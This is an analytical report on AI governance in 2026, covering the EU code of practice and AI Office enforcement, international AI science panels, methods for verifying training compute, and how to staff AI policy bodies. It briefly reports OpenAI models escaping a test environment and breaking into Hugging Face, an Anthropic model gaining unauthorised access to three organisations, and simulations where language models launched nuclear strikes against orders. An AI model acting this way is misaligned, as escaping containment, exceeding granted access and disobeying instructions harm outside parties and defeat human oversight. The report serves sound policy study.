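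One of the most disputed changes came in the third draft, which moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model had to assess to a list of risks to consider. The legal argument for the change was that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, whereas much simpler systems can discriminate. Civil rights groups objected that the change made it easier to neglect a harm that already affected people. The dispute was about what the law meant and whose harms should come first, which machine-learning expertise could not settle.

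Under the final code, companies must always assess four risks: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider whether their models pose other risks, including threats to fundamental rights.

Four of the 13 drafters, including Bengio and Samwald, now sit on the scientific panel. Haas would see this as an expert network keeping its influence after a rule is written. These members help the panel because they know why each clause is there, but they may be slow to see the code's faults.

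### How outside testing became a duty

The code's clause on external evaluation came from a technical concern that a developer testing its own model may miss a dangerous ability, either because its staff share the same assumptions or because a bad result would delay the release. Outside testers may try methods the developer did not think of.

The EU AI Act does not clearly require independent external testing. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate a model that poses systemic risk and to attack it deliberately to find its weaknesses. The Act's introductory text mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, so a company could argue that its own tests were enough.

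The third draft of the code asked companies to obtain outside assessments before putting a systemic-risk model on the market. The final version requires independent evaluators as well as internal ones. A company can go without independent evaluators only if its model is at least as safe as one already shown to be acceptable, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty in its results.

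Writing each part of the clause required different knowledge. Evaluators know how much access and time a serious test takes, and people with industry experience know that a rule with no exceptions would stall a release whenever qualified testers were busy. Lawyers had to define the exceptions narrowly enough that the rule would still apply in most cases.

The code is voluntary. A company that signs it can use it to show compliance with the Act, while one that refuses must show compliance another way. The Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, so if a signatory skipped outside testing without a good excuse, the Office would still have to persuade a court that the omission broke Article 55. The more specific the code is than the law, the more useful it is to engineers, but the more room there is to dispute whether departing from the code breaches the Act.

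### Who signed and what critics said

By mid-September 2025, the code had 27 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The complaint has some support, since the code has a clause on outside testing, which the Act's binding articles do not explicitly require. The reply is that a duty to use state-of-the-art methods has to mean something specific, and that a company may propose another way of meeting it. This is a fair answer in law, but a company that departs from the code probably has to explain itself in more detail, which makes the code less optional in practice.

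Other critics thought the companies had too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that developers had dedicated workshops with the chairs, while civil society groups had fewer chances to be heard. The usual defence is that developers know how their models work and would have to carry out the rules. Negotiators on chemical weapons relied on chemical companies for the same reasons.

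The finished text supports each side on different points. Developers did not get rid of outside testing, but the code lets each company set its own criteria for when a risk is acceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office therefore enforces definitions that come partly from the providers. She proposes a public classification of the choices behind safety claims, such as when to stop testing. The classification would not require companies to choose differently, but it would give the Office's staff something to compare.

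### Enforcement since August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies and covered safety and copyright. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

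If the two enforcement teams divided their 72 people, including managers and administrators, evenly among 30 companies, each company would get between two and three. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Eight think tanks asked for a larger enforcement staff of 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

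The Office's first serious test came from events it had not discovered itself. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three organisations that summer.

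The Office decided that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, monitoring and external evaluation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked for more information in November, including how many incidents had happened and what the companies had changed afterwards.

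It is unclear whether the Act covers the Hugging Face attack, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the models were being tested when they escaped. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article that calls this a murky area for enforcement. Engineers can reconstruct what the models did, but lawyers have to work out whether the exemption still applies once a test has harmed someone outside the company.

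An open letter to EU leaders in November pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. Such teams would need contributory expertise, because a lawyer reading a well-written test report could well miss that the test was too easy.

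By early December, all publicly reported enforcement steps were requests for information. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman had warned in September that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The same month, the German MEP Axel Voss said enforcement was not at the level he wanted. Four months is a short time to build a case against a large company, so the lack of fines does not show that the staff are failing. The Commission's political leaders also have reasons to be cautious. When Brussels announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

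## International AI science panels and verification research

The EU AI Office can demand evidence from companies that sell their models in the EU. No office has similar power over the United States and China, whose companies develop almost all the leading models. If the two governments agreed to limit AI, each would want evidence about the other from experts it trusted. Three groups of scientists are trying to build a shared view of the risks, while other researchers are working out how one state could check another's data centres.

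### Three ways to pool expert judgement

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of research, at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a UN committee. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

| | Safety Report | UN panel | IDAIS |
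|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 30 writers, with over 100 experts involved in all | 40 members with three-year terms | Senior scientists and governance specialists |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members | No formal role |
| Latest output | Second edition, February 2026 | Preliminary report, July 2026 | London statement, April 2026 |
| Recommends policies | No | No | Yes |

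Yoshua Bengio, who helped draft the EU's code of practice, chairs the Safety Report. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), specialists in each subject read the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the government nominees, senior researchers, civil society groups and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The writers decide which comments to accept. The nominees give only technical feedback and do not endorse any policy, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to take part. The Group of Scientific Experts had a similarly narrow mandate.

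China was among the 29 countries that nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition, but the United States was not. The US government had backed the first edition, and its officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition, but it declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether the administration disliked the content. It was also leaving other international agreements at the time.

The second edition focuses on risks from the most capable models, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The first also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. A narrower report is easier to make rigorous, but it may be less relevant to governments with other priorities. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that safety in developing countries is closely tied to inclusion, and that these countries also need fair access to data and computing power.

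China Daily drew attention to the report's passages on Chinese models and China's safety framework. The Center for International Security and Strategy, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested organising official talks with the United States around the report's three types of risk: misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. The two governments could adopt these categories without agreeing on how serious each risk is.

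### The UN panel

The UN panel has a broader membership. Arab News' *UN chief nominates 40 experts* reports that more than 2,600 people applied, from fields including machine learning, cybersecurity, public health and child development. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China and Russia voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. Two members are nevertheless American, and two are Chinese. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel.

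The AI panel's members first met in March 2026 and finished a preliminary report in about three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They had full discretion over the text, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. Line-by-line approval is slow, but it makes the findings harder for a government to disown later. The AI panel's first full report is due in 2027, and United Nations (2026) promises shorter briefs on particular subjects before then.

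Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's members have not shown how they secure its independence. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) does describe some protections. Members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. However, Minkara, of the UN's Washington information centre, notes that some members come from companies and governments. A promise to serve in a personal capacity doesn't remove a member's interest in an employer's success. The EU's scientific panel has a stricter rule on such ties.

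Oweke argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel has to balance independence, expertise and political legitimacy. Its legitimacy is strong among the 117 governments that voted for it but weak in the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. When the panel presented its findings in Geneva in July, the American government sent working-level officials. Its speaker stressed economic growth and AI adoption, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In the consultations before that meeting, governments ranked help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A panel that wrote mainly about extreme risks might therefore lose the attention of many of the governments that created it.

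The three groups also share some of their most prominent people. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and helped found IDAIS. The other three founders of IDAIS, Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Stuart Russell, are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Agreement among the three groups is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement among three separate teams would be. The UN panel's wider range of disciplines probably reduces this problem, but it does not fully solve it.

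### Whether the scientists' dialogues changed policy

IDAIS has met five times since October 2023, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Participants in Beijing recommended "red lines" that AI developers should not cross, and those in Shanghai discussed AI systems that do not do what people intend, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

The London statement was more specific. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories expect groups with very little technical skill to gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year. They asked governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on leading models and improve testing. The scientists met from 17 to 19 April, so their forecast should be fairly easy to judge by mid-2027.

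In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the Venice meeting with the scientists' appeal of 1955 that led to the Pugwash conferences. Pugwash gave Soviet scientists a specific argument about missile defence, and historians could look for that argument in later Soviet policy. Most IDAIS recommendations are more general, and many other people make them too, so their influence is harder to trace.

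The clearest connection is through Yao, whom MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists among the leaders of CnAISDA, China's AI safety institute, founded in June 2025. Haas argued that experts gain lasting influence when they take such posts. But Yao had already won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and might well have been chosen without IDAIS.

In May 2026 President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). The agreement came a month after the London meeting, but no published evidence connects the two. The Tsinghua centre thinks unofficial talks have already covered many of the technical questions and that the main obstacle is now political.

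Staffing could also become an obstacle. At the previous official talks, in May 2024, the United States reportedly sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its controls on chip exports. The Surprise Attack Conference of 1958 failed after a similar mismatch. Each government could avoid another mismatch by finding out beforehand what the other wants to discuss and sending both kinds of expert.

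### Checking one training run

Even if both governments agreed on the risks, they would still need a way to check each other. Suppose they agree to limit how many arithmetic operations a company may use to train a model, and a company declares the following training run.

1. The data centre has 10,000 AI chips.
2. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an NVIDIA H100.
3. The training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, partly because chips often have to wait for data.
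4. The run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.

Multiplying these gives 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6), or about 3 × 10^25 operations, which is about three times the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. An error in any of the four figures changes the total in the same proportion. For example, if the company used 20,000 chips instead of 10,000, the total would be about 6 × 10^25.

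| Figure | Who could check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | Chip-supply analysts and inspectors | Compare sales records with the machines in the building |
| 10^15 operations a second | Hardware-security engineers | Confirm the type of chip and look for tampering |
| 40 per cent of capacity | Machine-learning engineers | Repeat part of the training and compare it with power and network data |
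| 90 days | Inspectors and hardware-security engineers | Read meters and logs that the company cannot alter |

Lawyers would have to write the rules on when inspectors may enter a data centre and what they may see or copy. Diplomats would have to agree on the limit on training, and proposals differ by a factor of 1,000. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Four of them would ban training above a fixed number of operations. One sets the limit at 10^24, another at 10^25 and the other two at 10^27. The data centre in the example would reach the lowest limit in about three days, the middle one in 29 days and the highest in almost eight years.

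Machine-learning researchers can estimate what a model trained with a given amount of computation might be able to do, but the estimate needs regular revision as training becomes more efficient. How much danger to accept is a political decision, as it was with nuclear tests.

### What researchers can already find

Finding the chips is the most advanced part of this work. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It had matched only 15 per cent of the chips to particular data centres, though it was looking just for large ones.

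Satellite photographs can help identify large data centres, which need unusual cooling equipment. In one test, a program for identifying them found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100 chips need, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

The data centre in the example is therefore about the smallest that satellites can reliably find. One with 1,000 chips would probably escape notice, yet it could reach the lowest proposed limit in 29 days. A state could also disguise a larger site, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden data centres with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They based the 10-megawatt figure on a single study of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

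People can reveal violations that photographs miss, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) recommends protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using national intelligence. Governments have long used these methods. In 1991, for example, a defector helped expose Iraq's uranium programme. It is hard to say how well they would work for AI, because that depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are.

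### Methods that engineers still have to prove

Baker and colleagues also describe three technical methods: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Some chips already have suitable security features, but nobody has shown that these features would withstand a state determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect all three methods to remain vulnerable to cheating until engineers make substantial progress.

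Power readings could lead inspectors to mistake other work for AI training, because climate simulations and some financial calculations also use a lot of electricity at a steady rate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no published study has measured how often this would happen. A negotiator therefore could not estimate how many false alarms to expect, and uncertainty about false alarms badly damaged the test-ban talks in Geneva.

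*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for checking the data that enters and leaves a data centre.

1. The device sits on the cables and calculates a "hash" of all the data that passes, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the data.
2. The auditor receives only the hashes, while the company keeps the data.
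3. Later, the auditor chooses some hashes at random, and the company sends the matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility checks the data against the hashes and repeats the calculations to see whether they produce the declared results.

The auditor can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If a company has misreported a fraction *p* of its records, the chance that *k* random checks will find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If one record in every 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one.

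Like managed access at a chemical plant, the design protects the company's secrets. The company can also watch everything the device sends to the auditor, which matters because rival states would find it very hard to agree on a processor they both trusted.

Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. Other people would still have to search the building for hidden cables and find a way to repeat AI calculations exactly, which is difficult because the same model can give slightly different results each time. The device would make it harder to get the results of secret training out of the building, but it would not stop the training itself.

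Most of this work needs network engineers, cryptographers and chip designers, who may never have trained a large model. Judging whether the recorded data match the declared work requires machine-learning engineers. Baker and colleagues want companies and government testing institutes to run trials, and independent teams to try to defeat the equipment. Trials also helped prepare the seismic network for the test ban.

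### The argument that AI researchers should lead

Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control has reduced past dangers but is not ready for AI. Inspectors under a 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement can show whether a military AI system will behave dangerously.

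Fujimoto and Benz also cite experiments in which language models played military and political leaders in simulated conflicts. In one experiment, all five models escalated the conflict in some runs, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A later experiment found that models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against orders. If a government gave such a system real authority, the system might break an agreement the government meant to keep. Diplomats could not write useful rules against this without help from people who understand how models fail.

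Fujimoto and Benz discuss several objections. Inspections may expose a country's military weaknesses to its enemies. Some scholars think arms control can make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power, and others think it cannot change conflicting interests. AI also shares several features that made biological weapons hard to inspect. Many companies and countries do the research, and most of it has peaceful uses. In addition, New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

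Their main reply is that these difficulties make the risks more urgent. This does not answer the objections, because a problem can be urgent and still have no solution that both sides will accept. Their case for confidence-building measures and further talks is more convincing, because these would be useful even if a treaty proved impossible.

The argument supports giving AI researchers a leading role in verification research, which is most of what Fujimoto and Benz ask for. It gives much less reason to put researchers in charge of negotiations, and the 1958 Geneva talks show the risk of doing so without clear political instructions. Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to work with arms control specialists and learn how they think about verification and deterrence. In Collins and Evans's terms, the researchers would add interactional expertise in arms control to their contributory expertise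 in AI.

In April 2026, more than 100 experts from universities, governments, civil society and the AI industry met at Asilomar in California to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out the resulting principles. The conference's secretariat adopted them after the discussions, so they do not necessarily reflect the views of every participant.

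### What governments and AI employees asked for in 2026

Several public appeals in 2026 implied a need for people with these skills. On 23 November, UN chief Guterres called on governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, he asked the Security Council for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

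Six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security two weeks earlier. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised shared warnings about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed.

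In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many signatories presumably have the technical skills such an effort would need. A government that hired them would also have to deal with their ties to the companies it wanted to slow down.

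These appeals are good evidence of demand for testing and verification, but they do not themselves create jobs, and a year is very little time to train people. The UN panel concluded that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. If governments did agree on common tests by late 2027, many would probably have to rely on results from a few foreign institutes or from the developers themselves.

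## How to staff an AI policy body

A government that sets up an AI body should first decide what work it wants done, because a team that tests models well may be unable to draft a rule or negotiate a clause. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the technical skills involved in detail and sorts them into eight groups. The report is about how the American government could bring in outside experts during an AI emergency.

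- **Foundational research and safety engineering:** understanding and controlling how a model behaves.
- **Model evaluation and red-teaming:** measuring a model's abilities and attacking it to find weaknesses.
- **Multi-agent safety:** spotting collusion or runaway feedback when several AI systems interact.
- **Engineering and hardware:** monitoring computing use and shutting a model down safely.
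- **Adversarial defence:** protecting a model's weights and removing hidden triggers that an attacker has planted.
- **Application security:** blocking jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in text the model reads.
- **Data forensics:** finding contaminated training data and tracing where it came from.
- **Systems safety and risk governance:** checking a model's security against official standards.

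An appendix adds a ninth group, security engineering, which includes protecting data centres and controlling access to them. A testing body needs this skill to contain its own experiments, as the British institute learned in 2026.

### Matching skills to functions

| Function | Technical skills from the IAPS list | Expertise missing from the list |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Evaluation, foundational research, multi-agent safety, security engineering | Research management |
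| Judging biological and cyber threats | Evaluation, application security, adversarial defence | Microbiologists, network defenders, intelligence analysts |
| Drafting rules | Risk governance | Lawyers, officials who know the existing rules |
| Negotiating | Hardware, to say what an inspector could check | Diplomats, treaty lawyers, translators |
| Inspecting | Hardware, data forensics, security engineering | People trained in searches, interviews and confrontations |
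| Explaining results to ministers | Evaluation | Officials who can discuss a test and know what decision is due |

IAPS deliberately listed only technical AI skills. It expects emergency teams to also include specialists in fields such as biosecurity, chemical defence and cybersecurity, and people who know how agencies coordinate, but it does not analyse their roles. In one of its scenarios, someone uses a jailbroken model to design a new pathogen, then releases the pathogen. IAPS lists five groups of AI skills for the response and no biologists, though a footnote mentions working with them. AI specialists could work out how the attacker got past the safeguards, but they would need a biologist to judge how much the model's advice had helped.

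IAPS interviewees said that experts in both AI and another relevant field are extremely rare but often essential, partly because they can translate between specialists. Two groups usually need more time to develop a shared technical language than an emergency allows. A body should therefore have its biologists and model testers work together on routine evaluations, so that some of them learn to discuss the other field fluently before an emergency.

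The list also omits the people who do the hiring. IAPS found that federal recruiters often don't know enough to tell one kind of AI specialist from another, so a new body's first technical hires may have to spend much of their time choosing later hires.

### Permanent and fixed-term posts

Permanent staff can remember why a rule exists and what a company promised two years ago. IAPS objects that employing hundreds of specialists permanently at competitive salaries would cost too much, and that people working on the newest models have the most current knowledge. This is a good argument for emergency work, because emergencies are rare, but it is weaker for an institute that tests models every week.

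Permanent posts do not guarantee that people stay. The US Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 people for its AI Corps in 2024. Several have since resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer to leave.

The largest recent experiment with fixed terms is the US Tech Force, which places early-career technologists in federal agencies for two years. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief from a think tank that supports the Trump administration, reports that the program attracted more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. The first cohort had only 1,000 places. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that by May agencies had hired about 200 people, of whom 10 had started work. By mid-November about 500 had started. One official blamed slow onboarding and another blamed the legal preference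 for military veterans, neither of which more advertising would have solved.

An agency that hires people for two-year terms has to replace about half of them every year. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a House bill that would make it easier for them to stay. The government's personnel office wants at least 33 per cent of external hires to be early-career (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). That goal seems reasonable for an agency that wants to use AI, but a body that tests frontier models also needs people who have trained large ones.

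### Secondments, reserves and contractors

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, American universities and nonprofits can lend staff to the government and share the cost, but companies, which employ most of the relevant experts, cannot. The Pentagon has a separate exchange for company staff, which Mahmood proposes extending to AI jobs across the government. IAPS also describes appointments for consultants, who may not do work that regular employees already do. "Schedule A" appointments avoid that restriction but do not let an employer share the cost. Even these faster routes usually take three to six months.

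Secondment brings in people with current knowledge and usually lets them return to their old careers. But if their original employers keep paying them, the body may struggle to show that they are independent of those employers, a problem UNSCOM had in Iraq.

IAPS's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve. Experts would keep their ordinary jobs, get security clearances in advance and train together perhaps twice a year. In an emergency they could serve for up to 130 days a year as "special government employees", a status with somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules. Mahmood proposes a similar reserve, starting with a $100 million programme at the Pentagon.

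Neither reserve exists yet, so there are no results to judge. The main difficulty is that a company whose model has caused an emergency will need its best engineers at the same time as the government does. If the company lends them to the government, they may end up investigating their own employer. A reserve would work better if it drew heavily on universities, nonprofits and companies that do not build frontier models.

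Contractors can be quicker to redirect because many already have clearances and access to government systems. IAPS suggests keeping some on retainer and paying them only for the hours they work. The agency still needs enough expertise of its own to recognize poor work.

### Fellowships and training

Fellowships place technologists in government for a limited time, and donors often pay for them. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that the organisation had placed 130 people in Congress, and that 35 of them (27 per cent) became full-time congressional staff. TechCongress says more than two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, says its fellowship has helped engineers, lawyers, doctors and other professionals move into public service.

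These accounts come from the organisations themselves and have no comparison group. People who apply for such a fellowship already want to work in government, so many might have got jobs there without it.

Better evidence comes from four American fellowships that do not specialise in AI. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?* uses data on more than 2,000 applicants to compare fellows with finalists who did not take part. It measures how much government employment changed in each group, which removes any fixed difference between the groups. In the year after the programme, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job. The gap then shrank but was still significant eight years after fellows started.

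The effect may be smaller for AI specialists, who can earn far more elsewhere. The study also measured only where people worked, not whether their offices made better decisions.

Training existing officials is probably the cheapest option, since they already know how government works and many have clearances. *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship*, from Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy, describes a six-week pilot course for congressional staff. A good course of that length might teach officials to question a test result, but not to run the test themselves.

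### Pay and security clearance

The top salary on the ordinary American federal scale was $195,200 in 2025, which Mahmood compares with median pay of more than $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. An agency can pay a bonus of up to 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent with special permission, but total pay normally cannot exceed $250,600. Someone at the top of the scale reaches that ceiling with a bonus of 28 per cent. The personnel office can lift the ceiling for posts it considers critical. Mahmood wants Congress to let agencies hire up to 20 AI experts each on more flexible terms.

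Donors can sometimes pay more than the government. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 to more than $200,000 for fellows working on AI security in federal offices, and at least $250,000 for senior fellows. This narrows the pay gap, but it means that donors are paying officials' salaries.

Security clearances can take longer than hiring. According to IAPS, a Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take from six months to over a year. Applicants must be US citizens, but most people with AI doctorates in the United States were born abroad. Illegal drug use in the past year, including marijuana use in states that have legalised it, often disqualifies an applicant. Some agencies let people start on an interim clearance, but others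 restrict interim clearances so heavily that the holder can do little useful work.

Clearing people before an emergency is cheap by comparison. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 200 reservists would cost a little over $1 million. A body can also keep as much of its testing unclassified as possible, which lets it employ foreign specialists and people still waiting for clearance.

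### Former company staff and their shares

The usual objection to hiring from AI companies is the risk of capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. A former employee may share old colleagues' assumptions, own shares in the company or hope to return. The usual reply is that few other people have recent knowledge of the technology. IAPS reports that the frontier companies employ hundreds of safety and security researchers with practical experience of the systems most likely to be involved in a crisis. University researchers are less likely to own company shares, but they are less used to urgent operational work.

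The case for hiring engineers from AI companies is convincing for testing, because a tester who has never trained a frontier model may miss an obvious trick. It is much less convincing for deciding what a company must do about the result, which mostly requires policy expertise. A body could therefore hire company engineers as testers and keep them out of enforcement decisions. The removal of Collin Burns from the American centre shows that a government can also be too strict about industry ties and lose a qualified director because of his last employer.

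Shares are a more concrete problem. Suppose a tester holds $2 million of a company's stock and a bad result would lower its price by 5 per cent. Publishing that result would cost the tester $100,000, about half the top ordinary federal salary. AI companies also pay staff partly in shares that become theirs only if they stay for an agreed time. Someone on a short secondment cannot yet sell those shares and would lose them by resigning. Several safeguards are available, each covering a different part of the problem.

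- **Divestment** means selling the shares. It removes the financial interest completely and suits senior or permanent staff, but few people would do it for a few weeks of service.
- **Recusal** keeps a person out of decisions about a particular company. It is easy to arrange in a body with many testers. However, a shareholder in one AI company may also gain when a rival fails a test, so someone who keeps the shares may have to stay out of both companies' cases.
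- **Information barriers** stop a seconded engineer from seeing competitors' secrets. They protect the competitors but do little about biased judgement.
- **Cooling-off periods** limit what officials may do after they leave. American law, for example, bars senior officials from lobbying their former department for a year.
- **Published methods** let outsiders repeat a test and look for mistakes, even if nobody has noticed a conflict of interest. A body cannot publish details that would help an attacker, and publication does not help much with judgements about policy.

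Officials who leave for AI companies pose a harder problem than those who arrive from them. An official who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it, though a reputation for thorough testing could also impress an employer. A one-year ban on working for any AI company would reduce the temptation but bar technical staff from most of the jobs they are qualified for. IAPS warns that restrictions lasting much longer than the period of service could deter people from short appointments. A sensible compromise would be a long restriction for directors and people who decide cases, with the body paying their salaries while it lasts, and a short one for junior testers.

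### Donor-funded fellows

The Horizon Institute has drawn the most criticism over its funding. It received $2.9 million in initial funding from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The newspaper links both funders to Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, and to effective altruism, a movement in which many people believe AI could cause a catastrophe.

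A Politico investigation, summarised in Fortune (2023), found that three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a fellow funded by Open Philanthropy, and that a fourth senator's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, is quoted in the Washington Examiner. He said the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress, where they might write rules for the industry, and called this a conflict of interest.

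The critics disagree about which way the fellows would push policy. Those quoted in 2023 feared that attention to long-term dangers would distract Congress from regulating companies now. The Washington Examiner was more concerned about fellows' work on export controls, which restrict what chip companies can sell. It noted that Senator Jim Banks had introduced a bill on chip exports after hosting a Horizon fellow, but found no evidence that the fellow had shaped the bill.

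Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, does not select fellows by ideology and lets the host office direct their work. It had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This balance is evidence against party bias, but critics worried about a shared view of AI, which people in both parties can hold.

TechCongress has rules that limit its funders' influence. It takes no money from companies, gets no more than 20 per cent of its budget from any one funder, and gives funders no say in who becomes a fellow or where fellows work. A government could require the same of any organisation that pays people to work in government offices. It could also pay the fellows itself, as UNMOVIC did with its inspectors.

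Similar accusations continued in 2026. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI's dangers. Ahmed (2026) made a comparable charge in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* about the UN's scientific panel and donors who had financed AI companies. A funding link does not show that anyone changed a finding, but a body is better off disclosing such links itself than waiting for a journalist to find them.

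### A body of 100 posts

The table divides 100 posts in each of three bodies. The numbers are illustrative judgement, and no experiment supports them.

| Staff | Testing institute | Regulator | Treaty secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers and model testers | 35 | 16 | 12 |
| Security and hardware engineers | 12 | 8 | 28 |
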